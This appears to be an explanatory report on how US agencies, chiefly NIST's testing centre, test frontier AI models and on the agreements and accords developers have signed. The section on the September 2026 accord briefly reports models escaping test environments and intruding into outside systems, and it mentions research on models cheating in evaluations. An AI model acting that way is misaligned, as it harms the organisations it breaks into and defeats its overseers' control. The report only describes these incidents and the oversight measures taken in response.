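# Government Testing of, and Agreements with, Frontier AI Developers

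## Which government bodies deal with frontier AI developers, and what can each do?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions, drafting letters, and carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so a government that wants to examine frontier models has to keep going back to the few companies that build them, most of which are American.

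A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in software and writing code that exploits it. Safeguards are the measures that keep users from using those capabilities to cause harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Developers run their own tests of both, but government evaluators may bring knowledge that a company lacks, especially classified knowledge about weapons and about what hostile states can already do.

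The case for testing before release rests mostly on timing. Before release, the developer can repair a weak safeguard before any outsider exploits it. After release, everyone with access has the model's capabilities too, and if the developer has published the weights (the numbers learned in training, which are in effect the model itself), nobody can recall the copies. Early access also gives defenders a head start. Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary framework in which the government sees certain models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" do. The government also helps choose those partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure before attackers have the same tools.

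### Five roles

The term "government oversight" covers several different activities, and a body that does one often has no power to do the others.

- Writing standards means publishing common definitions, methods or practices, such as how to run a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) so that two laboratories get comparable results. A standard binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it.
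- Testing means running a model on tasks to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold.
- Agreeing terms means settling with a developer, in writing, what the government may see, when it may see it, and what it may do with the results.
- Endorsing or certifying means telling other people that a model is good enough. An endorsement is a public expression of approval. A certificate is a formal finding that the model meets a stated requirement.
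- Restricting means ordering a developer to delay, limit or withdraw a model, with a penalty for disobedience.

Governments need a statute to restrict developers. In the United States, the president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order can bind a private company only if an act of Congress authorizes it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety data with the government. A certificate also needs a statute to have legal effect, though officials can endorse a model informally without one. An agreement requires only the developer's consent and an agency with authority to sign. Issuing voluntary standards does not require developers' consent.

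Anyone can test a model whose weights are on the internet, and the US government has repeatedly tested Chinese models of this kind without an agreement with their developers. Before a model is released, only the developer has copies, so the government needs either the developer's permission or a law that compels access.

Older safety regimes tend to put several of these roles in one agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data, and prescribes national safety standards. For frontier AI, the United States splits these roles among different bodies. The one that does most of the testing cannot impose requirements. Another can impose restrictions, but it was set up to control exports.

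### The bodies and their powers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US measurement and standards agency. Its guidance on AI is voluntary. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is part of NIST. It tests models and signs agreements with their developers, but has no power to compel a test or stop a release.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in the same department as CAISI. It administers export controls, under which a company may need a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or shares them with foreign nationals in the United States. Congress gave it that power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and violations carry civil and criminal penalties. BIS has no general authority over AI safety and can impose restrictions only through export controls. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows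 US science and technology policy, reported in 2025 that CAISI would regularly coordinate with BIS. A developer that invites CAISI in is therefore also dealing with a department that can restrict its model within the limits of export law, although CAISI itself cannot.

Executive Order 14409 gave a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The order calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) run the process and are to consult Commerce (through NIST), among others. Designation brings a model within the voluntary early-access framework. It does not work as a permit, because the White House added a clause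 that rules out reading that section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Like CAISI, it has no statutory power over developers. The two have worked together both under their present names and when each was called an AI safety institute. The projects NIST lists include a joint pre-deployment evaluation from that earlier period.

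The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act is binding and allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it and fine its provider.

| Body | Writes standards | Tests | Agrees terms | Certifies | Restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes, voluntary | Through CAISI | Through CAISI | No | No |
| CAISI | Helps to draft them | Yes, unclassified | Yes | No | No |
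| BIS | No | No | Conditions on export licences | No | Yes, through export controls |
| NSA | Sets the threshold for "covered" models | Yes, classified, cyber only | Helps to design the voluntary framework | No | Not under Order 14409 |
| UK AISI | Publishes methods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Guidelines and a code of practice | Yes, by legal power | Through the code | No | Yes, under the AI Act |

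None of these bodies certifies frontier models as safe, so a government test that a developer mentions in its publicity does not amount to official approval.

### Why a standards agency does the testing

The United States gave this job to NIST, an agency with no power to regulate, partly because NIST already worked on AI. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie traces NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI back to the first Trump administration. That is generous, since the work of those years concerned AI standards in general. But a law that took effect in January 2021 told NIST to develop measurement methods and a voluntary risk framework for AI, so a president who wanted a testing centre in 2023 could build one there without waiting for a new act.

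The work also suits a measurement laboratory, because nobody yet knows how to test these models well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A separate NIST report on how to judge AI standards lists testing and evaluation methods among the most urgently needed standards. It also describes the American approach as one in which industry leads the development of standards and government helps. An agency used to working this way already has habits and contacts that a new regulator would have to build.

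Without a law that compels access, the government sees an unreleased model only if the company lets it, and a company has less to fear from a laboratory that cannot fine it. The Commerce Department has relied on this, describing the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. But access lasts only as long as companies are willing to give it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the centre's continuation in 2025 but said, as MacKenzie quotes him, that lawmakers still had to give it enough "resources and authority".

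### One centre, three names

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following President Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the institute worked with more than 200 academic institutions, companies and foreign allies on benchmarks for assessing risk, best practices, and guiding responsible innovation. President Trump repealed the Biden order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The repeal ended the requirement that companies share safety data, which was the compulsory part of the scheme, but the institute survived, having relied on voluntary cooperation from the start.

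In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He presented this as a release from regulation, writing, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," according to Broadband Breakfast. But the institute's guidelines had been voluntary, so he had no such limit to lift and could change only its choice of subjects and its tone.

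The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. The change probably follows from an order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary spam filters as well as frontier models. The centre's second name, CAISI, appears on most of its published work, and this report uses it for all periods.

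### What the centre is for now

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists six tasks that are almost word for word the six SSTI recorded in June 2025. "SI" has replaced "AI", and "NIST staff" has replaced two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The centre's mandate did not change when it was renamed in the autumn.

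One task is to help write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems. A current draft covers how to evaluate "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. Another task is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Since June 2026, classified measurement of cyber capabilities has had a separate process, in which the NSA's director makes the final decision.

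In these evaluations the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The page does not define "demonstrable", but the plain sense is a danger that an evaluator can show in a test today rather than one that is forecast. Cybersecurity fits easily, because an evaluator can give the model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it breaks in. The examples do not include the risk that a model might deceive its developers or escape their control. This does not mean the centre ignores such behaviour, because "such as" leaves the list open and the same page links to the centre's own research on models that cheat in evaluations. A director could cite the wording either to drop the subject or to pursue it.

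The centre compares US systems with those of adversaries and tracks who is adopting the foreign ones. It also checks foreign systems for security holes, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". The centre needs no agreements with developers for this work because the models are mostly open-weight. NIST lists assessments of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and of GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released that June.

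The remaining tasks are to coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The centre's purpose has changed more since 2023 than its day-to-day practice. The original institute was meant to work with allies to make AI safe and trustworthy in a broad sense. The present centre serves national security and American competitiveness, and part of its job is to argue against other countries' rules. Testing by agreement, voluntary guidance and joint work with the British have all continued. So has the international network of testing institutes that the US government first convened in San Francisco, though "measurement" has replaced "safety" in its name.

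### Where the centre sits

The centre's formal place in government has also changed little. NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee in June 2025 that the centre would continue to operate within NIST, and the centre's page is still on NIST's website. In practice, though, the White House has become more involved with it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By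 early November, two former officials had told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

None of this gives the centre a new legal power, since neither White House office can order a company to hand over a model. But it does bring the centre, which does unclassified testing on $10 million a year and has no permanent director, closer to the NSA's decisions. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, a post Kratsios also holds, before designating a covered frontier model.

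## What have developers agreed with the US government?

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have twice promised a US president that they would regulate themselves. Between those promises, five companies signed agreements that let government evaluators examine their models, including unreleased ones. CAISI's early access to American models depends on these agreements.

### The 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments about particular models covered only future models more powerful than the best then available, which included OpenAI's GPT-4.

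The commitment closest to government testing was to red-team major new models before release, with testers deliberately trying to make them do something harmful. The companies promised to involve independent experts in this work and to look for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased weights against theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on each model's abilities and limits, study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change.

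None of this gave the government a model to test. The Commerce Department's new AI division did not exist until November 2023, and companies first agreed to give it access the following year. ABC News merges two steps when it describes companies under Biden as agreeing to share details with the division.

The companies said they intended to keep the 2023 commitments until regulation covering much the same subjects came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments still stand in principle, though each company judges for itself whether it is keeping them.

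### The 2024 memoranda

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of how the parties intend to cooperate, usually without enforceable duties. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release.

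The institute and the companies also agreed to research together how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two developers. NIST described the agreements as building on President Biden's order and on the 2023 commitments. In those commitments, the two developers and other companies had promised to let outside experts test their models, and the agreements made the institute one of those outside testers.

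### Renegotiation and three new agreements

The Trump administration kept the memoranda but changed them. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said, in one clause, that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025.

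NIST did not name the earlier partners in that clause, but a spokesperson confirmed that they were Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes the spokesperson as saying that these partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, likewise reported that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST did not say when the agreements were renegotiated or which terms had changed.

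Axios noted that the three new agreements came a day after news that the administration was considering more oversight of AI models, possibly including clearance before release. That prospect gave the companies a reason to show that voluntary access worked, although none of them cited this as its motive. The centre had a new director, Chris Fall, after officials pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within four days of his starting the job. Fall resigned a few months later.

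NIST said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

Microsoft's agreement seems to go somewhat beyond access. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, the company also agreed to work with government scientists on tests for unexpected behaviour, and to develop shared datasets and procedures for evaluating its models. Microsoft also signed a parallel agreement with the UK AI Security Institute.

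### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Since NIST did not list the changed terms, the best public evidence is a comparison of its two announcements.

| Point | August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI | May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, to "major new models" | Yes |
| Access after release | Yes | Yes, for "post-deployment assessment" |
| Research on reducing risks | Yes | Not mentioned. Research is to assess capabilities and advance AI security |
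| Feedback to developers | On possible safety improvements, in collaboration with the UK institute | To support "voluntary product improvements". No mention of the UK |
| Models with reduced safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers supply them "frequently" |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | The agreements support it |
| Officials from other agencies | Not mentioned | They may take part in evaluations |
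| Policy basis | Biden's order and the 2023 commitments | Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan |

Access before and after release survived the change of president. Most of the additions concern national security.

Evaluators can learn much more from a model with reduced safeguards. If an evaluator asks an ordinary commercial model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the model will probably refuse, and the evaluator learns little about whether it knows the answer. With a version that does not refuse, the evaluator can measure the underlying capability, then test separately how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Developers would also least like to lose control of such a version. NIST said that developers "frequently" provide these models, but nothing in its announcement requires them to. Because NIST was describing existing practice when it announced the three new agreements, developers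 had probably been supplying such models well before then.

Classified testing lets the government use questions that it cannot show to a company because they would reveal what it knows about weapons or foreign hacking. CAISI's own mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably supply much of the expertise and the secure facilities. Many of these agencies sit on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The institute set up the taskforce in November 2024, after that year's announcement. NIST said in 2026 that evaluators from across government may join the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A company that signs with CAISI can now expect people from several agencies to see how its model performs.

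The omissions are harder to interpret. In 2024 the government and the companies planned to work together on ways to reduce risks, but in 2026 NIST mentioned only assessing capabilities and advancing security. CAISI evidently still tells developers about weaknesses, since the agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements". It may have ended the joint research on remedies or just stopped publicizing it. The missing reference to Britain probably matters less, because the two institutes have continued to work together and Microsoft signed with both.

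NIST's 2026 announcement never uses the word "safety", which appears throughout the 2024 one, and gives prominence to "national security", a term the earlier announcement didn't use. The new agreements are also meant to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition", a purpose missing from the 2024 announcement. So CAISI may use what it learns from an American model to judge how far ahead of China the United States is, as well as whether the model is dangerous.

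Press releases exaggerate this kind of difference because each administration wanted to show its own priorities. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, concluded that the centre's main work had stayed much the same despite the new rhetoric.

### What each side gives and gets

A developer gives CAISI early access to a model that may be its most valuable secret, often with weaker safeguards than the version customers will use. NIST has not said whether evaluators receive the model's weights or use the model remotely on the company's computers. The difference matters to a developer worried about leaks, because evaluators with only remote access cannot leak a copy of the model.

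In return, the developer gets test results that may draw on classified knowledge, and can deal with one office instead of many. OpenAI, at least, appears to value the arrangement, and has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. A developer may also support the centre because it prefers a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.

The government contributes staff time and expertise, and learns about new capabilities before the public and foreign governments do.

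Neither announcement mentions requiring developers to act on what evaluators find. NIST referred to "potential" improvements in 2024 and "voluntary" ones in 2026. It also did not specify how long before release a company must provide a model, how long CAISI has to finish its tests, or what happens if a company withholds a model. NIST did not define a "major" model, so it is unclear whether a developer must submit an update that makes an existing model much better at hacking, for example.

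Under the announced terms, a company could hand over a model the night before launch, receive a list of serious flaws, and release the model unchanged without breaking its agreement. The signed agreements may contain stricter terms. But if they let the government delay a release, the government would probably have said so, particularly in May 2026, when it was under pressure to look firm.

### Have Meta or Amazon signed?

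On 23 June 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds, from the same report, that officials applied the pressure by email and that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review. Meta said it hoped to sign the agreement soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

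It is unclear whether Meta then signed, or what it would have been signing. Three weeks before the *Times* report, Executive Order 14409 had called for a separate voluntary framework for early access. The White House finalised that framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A company could therefore have joined the framework, signed with CAISI, or done both without the public knowing.

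Amazon's position is even less certain. It made the 2023 commitments and builds its own general-purpose models, but NIST did not name it in either announcement. If Meta was the last major holdout in June, either Amazon had signed an unannounced agreement or the *Times*'s sources did not count it as a major developer. The second explanation seems more likely, since Amazon is better known for renting out computing power, including to Anthropic, than for its own models.

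### The September 2026 accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

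*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of the environments meant to contain them.

The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

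1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
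3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

Large companies, especially banks, already manage financial risk in much this way, with one group running the controls, another checking them, and outside auditors checking both. An audit of an AI company's controls checks whether its monitoring would catch a model that tried to break into another system, while a CAISI evaluation tests whether the model could break in. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the audit more broadly, as a check on whether the AI systems work as their designers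 intended. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, agree with Mascellino that the auditors are to examine the controls.

The reported terms give the government no part in any of the four layers. A company does not have to show a model to CAISI, or send an auditor's report to an agency or the public. The accord only has the companies meet to discuss standards, and does not let one company inspect another, though Trump told reporters that they were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

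Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. He said he might appoint a board of about ten people to watch over the companies and would soon name an official to oversee the agreement. By early November he had set up a body called the Super Intelligence Force, but ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

Critics focused on this gap. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies can still decide how broad and deep their own oversight should be (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan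 was more favourable. He saw an attempt to balance regulation with room to innovate, including in making models safer.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. The board committee and the clause on unintended hacking go beyond the 2023 commitments, but the reported terms contain no equivalent of the companies' 2023 promise to publish reports on their models.

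### Who has signed what

The table covers the largest American developers, plus Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. "None announced" does not rule out a private agreement.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Testing agreement with CAISI | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
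| Google | July 2023 | May 2026 (Google DeepMind) | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2026 | No |
| xAI | No | May 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | July 2023 | None announced | Yes |
| Amazon | July 2023 | None announced | No |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | None announced | Yes |

Microsoft's testing agreement still applies even though Microsoft did not sign the accord. Meta signed the accord, but doing so does not give CAISI access to Meta's unreleased models.

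## What legal form do the US agreements take?

Neither the government nor the five companies that let CAISI test their models appear to have published their agreements. No copy seems to have been released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to see government records. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding and the 2026 ones "agreements". A court would look at the terms, rather than the name, to determine what the parties owe each other.

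The best public guide to how NIST writes AI agreements is the template it published for its AI consortium, a group of organisations that work with NIST on how to measure AI. The template is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a kind of contract that Congress created for federal laboratories. It governs the consortium's shared research and excludes national security testing, so it is not evidence of what any developer has promised about an unreleased model.

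### Four kinds of agreement

NIST can choose between several instruments, depending on who the other party is and what is to change hands.

| Instrument | What binds | Who signs | Can money move? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | Usually nothing enforceable, unless particular clauses show that the parties meant to be bound | An authorised official and a company representative | Not normally | As the text provides, usually when either side withdraws |
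| CRADA | The signed terms, plus the rules in 15 U.S.C. 3710a | The laboratory's director, with the agency's permission, and someone who can bind the partner | From the partner to the laboratory only | By its own terms. The consortium template allows 30 days' notice |
| Data transfer agreement | Limits on how the recipient may use, keep and disclose what it receives | Authorised representatives of both sides | NIST's published example has no payment clause | NIST's example has an end date and allows 30 days' notice |
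| Agreement between agencies | The terms, within each agency's legal powers | Authorised officials of both agencies | Yes, if a statute allows it | As the text provides |

No general statute defines a memorandum of understanding, and normally neither side can sue if the other changes its mind. But a court may treat parts of the document as a contract if it contains a definite exchange of promises and the official who signed it had authority to commit the government. A confidentiality clause is the most likely part to qualify, because a developer that hands over an unreleased model will want a binding commitment about who may see it.

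CRADAs have a firmer legal basis, because Congress authorised them in 1986, mainly to get inventions out of federal laboratories and into industry. Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code defines a CRADA as an agreement in which a federal laboratory and at least one non-federal party each contribute resources to "specified research or development efforts". Both sides may contribute staff, services, equipment or intellectual property, but only the non-federal parties may contribute money.

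Under a CRADA, a developer could pay NIST for its evaluators' time, and NIST could use the money to hire people outside its normal staffing limits. That would help a testing centre with a small budget but make it financially dependent on the company whose model it tests. The statute requires agencies that use CRADAs to review their conduct rules for conflicts of interest, though its examples concern employees who negotiate with past or present employers. Nothing public suggests that any developer pays CAISI.

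The laboratory's director can sign a CRADA if the parent agency allows it. The agency's head may also reserve 30 days to reject the agreement or demand changes, and must explain either decision to the laboratory in writing. NIST's parent agency is the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary could choose to review each NIST CRADA.

A company can enforce a CRADA against the government in court. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had broken a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary information. If a company's secrets leaked under an ordinary memorandum, the company would first have to persuade a court that the memorandum was a contract.

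A data transfer agreement is narrower than a CRADA. It sets out what the recipient may do with particular software or data, but does not necessarily commit either side to joint research.

Agreements between federal agencies take a different form because a CRADA must, by definition, include a non-federal party. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's central purchasing. Under it, CAISI helps evaluate AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a GSA platform through which federal agencies use AI tools. Such a memorandum creates no obligations for the developers whose products GSA considers. One agency can pay another for work only if a law permits it, such as the Economy Act of 1932. Agencies normally settle disputes with each other within the executive branch instead of suing.

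### What a consortium member signs up to

The Federal Register (2023) notice that launched the consortium, then attached to the AI Safety Institute, required members to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST uses CRADAs routinely and has a similar 14-page agreement for a consortium on food testing. More than 280 organisations had taken part in the AI consortium by May 2026, when NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from its name (NIST, 2026).

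NIST lists Anthropic, Amazon and Apple among the consortium's members, so Anthropic has a consortium agreement as well as its testing agreement. But Amazon's membership doesn't show that it has agreed to let CAISI test its models.

The main duty in the template, set out in clause 3.2, is only to use reasonable efforts. A party has to make a sensible attempt at its share of the work but does not guarantee a result. A member would probably not be in breach if the dataset it promised turned out to be useless, but it might be if it never tried to supply it.

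Clause 5.1 covers inventions, and the statute sets much of its content. A company may keep title to anything its own employees invent alone, and normally gives the government a free, permanent licence to use the invention for government purposes. If a NIST employee makes or helps to make an invention, the laboratory must ensure that the company can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. In a consortium, where several companies may want the same invention, the laboratory must offer them rights that together amount to such a licence. These rules matter more for a new chip or chemical process than for a test score, but a better method of evaluating models could also have commercial value.

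Under clause 7.2, the member agrees to indemnify the government, which means covering certain losses the government might suffer from the work. Federal agencies seldom do the same for the member, because the Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids them to take on open-ended liabilities that Congress has not funded, so the member bears more of the risk. That may be one reason some public bodies cannot sign a standard CRADA. NIST may let organisations legally barred from CRADAs join under a different agreement.

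### Confidential data and a journalist's request

Suppose a developer in the consortium gives NIST the questions and scores from its private tests of how often a model invents facts, and marks the files confidential. NIST's researchers run the same questions on several models to check whether the scores are reliable. A journalist then files a FOIA request for everything NIST holds on the project.

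FOIA does not apply to a private developer's own files, but it does apply to the copies at NIST. Clause 4.1 of the template deals with proprietary information and FOIA requests. The clause could not protect the files on its own, because an agency cannot escape FOIA by promising a company secrecy. To withhold them, NIST needs one of the law's nine exemptions. *Freedom of Information Act*, a guide from the Office of the National Cyber Director, gives national security and confidential business information as examples.

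The clause cannot by itself justify withholding records, but the CRADA statute forbids the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a partner provides during the research. FOIA's third exemption covers material that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and its fourth covers confidential commercial information directly. NIST would probably cite both exemptions to withhold the questions and the private scores.

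If NIST wanted to release them, a 1987 executive order would require it to notify the developer first and consider any objections. If NIST rejected those objections, the developer could sue to stop the release. If NIST refused the request, the journalist could appeal within the department and then sue.

The developer must also have kept the material secret. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the fourth exemption covers commercial information that its owner customarily and actually treats as private, at least when the government has assured the owner of privacy. If the developer had already published half of its questions with an earlier model, NIST would have little basis for withholding that half.

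NIST's own results get weaker protection. The laboratory's director can choose to shield them from disclosure for up to five years, but only if they would have counted as confidential had a company supplied them. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend that period to as much as 30 years for information that needs that long to reach the market. Congress gave nuclear technology as its example, and scores for an AI model seem unlikely to qualify. The journalist might therefore get NIST's results years before the questions behind them, if the questions are ever released.

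A journalist is most likely to obtain agendas, emails and minutes, with any confidential passages blacked out. This has already happened with the real consortium. In April 2024, Feathers asked NIST for the agendas and minutes of the consortium, its steering committee and its working groups. NIST sent documents with an interim reply and later completed the request (Feathers, 2024, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*).

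NIST may also want to publish the study. Clause 4.5 gives the developer 30 days before publication to check the draft for confidential questions, or for inventions on which it wants to file a patent application first. This right to review the paper does not include a right to approve it. The developer could insist that its confidential data be removed, since the statute forbids their disclosure, but that would not entitle it to suppress an embarrassing conclusion that NIST could support without them.

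If the developer then left the consortium, NIST would still have to protect the data, because the statutory ban depends on how NIST obtained the information and has no expiry date.

### The exclusion of national security testing

The example works only because the tests concern invented facts. Clause 4.6 excludes national security testing from the consortium's work and leaves it to a separate agreement, so it would have ruled out tests of whether the developer's model could help someone make a nerve agent.

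That clause is the strongest reason not to read the template as a version of the testing agreements, because it excludes the work for which the bilateral agreements largely exist. Such work needs rules on security clearances, on where evaluators may keep a model whose safeguards the developer has removed, and on whether the developer may see the test questions. A consortium of more than 280 organisations has little reason to include such rules in its agreement.

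The consortium's role may have changed in 2026. NIST (2026) restarted a consortium group on chemical and biological security to share approaches to measurement and evaluation, which it could presumably do without testing anyone's unreleased model. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, a summary of NIST's notice, reports that requirements for classified or national security work would follow the relaunch. The consortium could therefore take on some of this work later, under rules NIST has yet to write.

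### How members change the terms or leave

Clause 6.1 covers amendment, and clause 6.2 lets a party leave on 30 days' notice. When NIST renamed the consortium in 2026, it could change the name and purpose on its own, but it needed the members' signatures to change their contracts. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, its Technology Partnerships Office sent draft amendments to every original member with an active CRADA. Whoever signs must have authority to bind the organisation, which the scientist in charge of a member's research may not have.

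A member can refuse the new terms, but NIST can then end its agreement with that member. NIST's announcement in May said that existing members "must sign" the amendment, although the official notice said only that NIST might ask them to.

The amendment added strict limits on publicity. Members may describe their role in the consortium only in a short statement written by NIST, which includes a disclaimer of endorsement. They may also repost NIST's own announcements. Members must send NIST a draft of any opinion article for clearance before publishing it. The clearance requirement goes well beyond protecting secrets, since it could give a government press office influence over what members write about the consortium's work, including criticism.

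A consortium member's CRADA must name everyone who works on the consortium's research for that member, even informally, and both sides must sign an amendment before anyone new can begin. This would be inconvenient for a developer with a large and changing research staff, but it lets NIST know exactly who is taking part.

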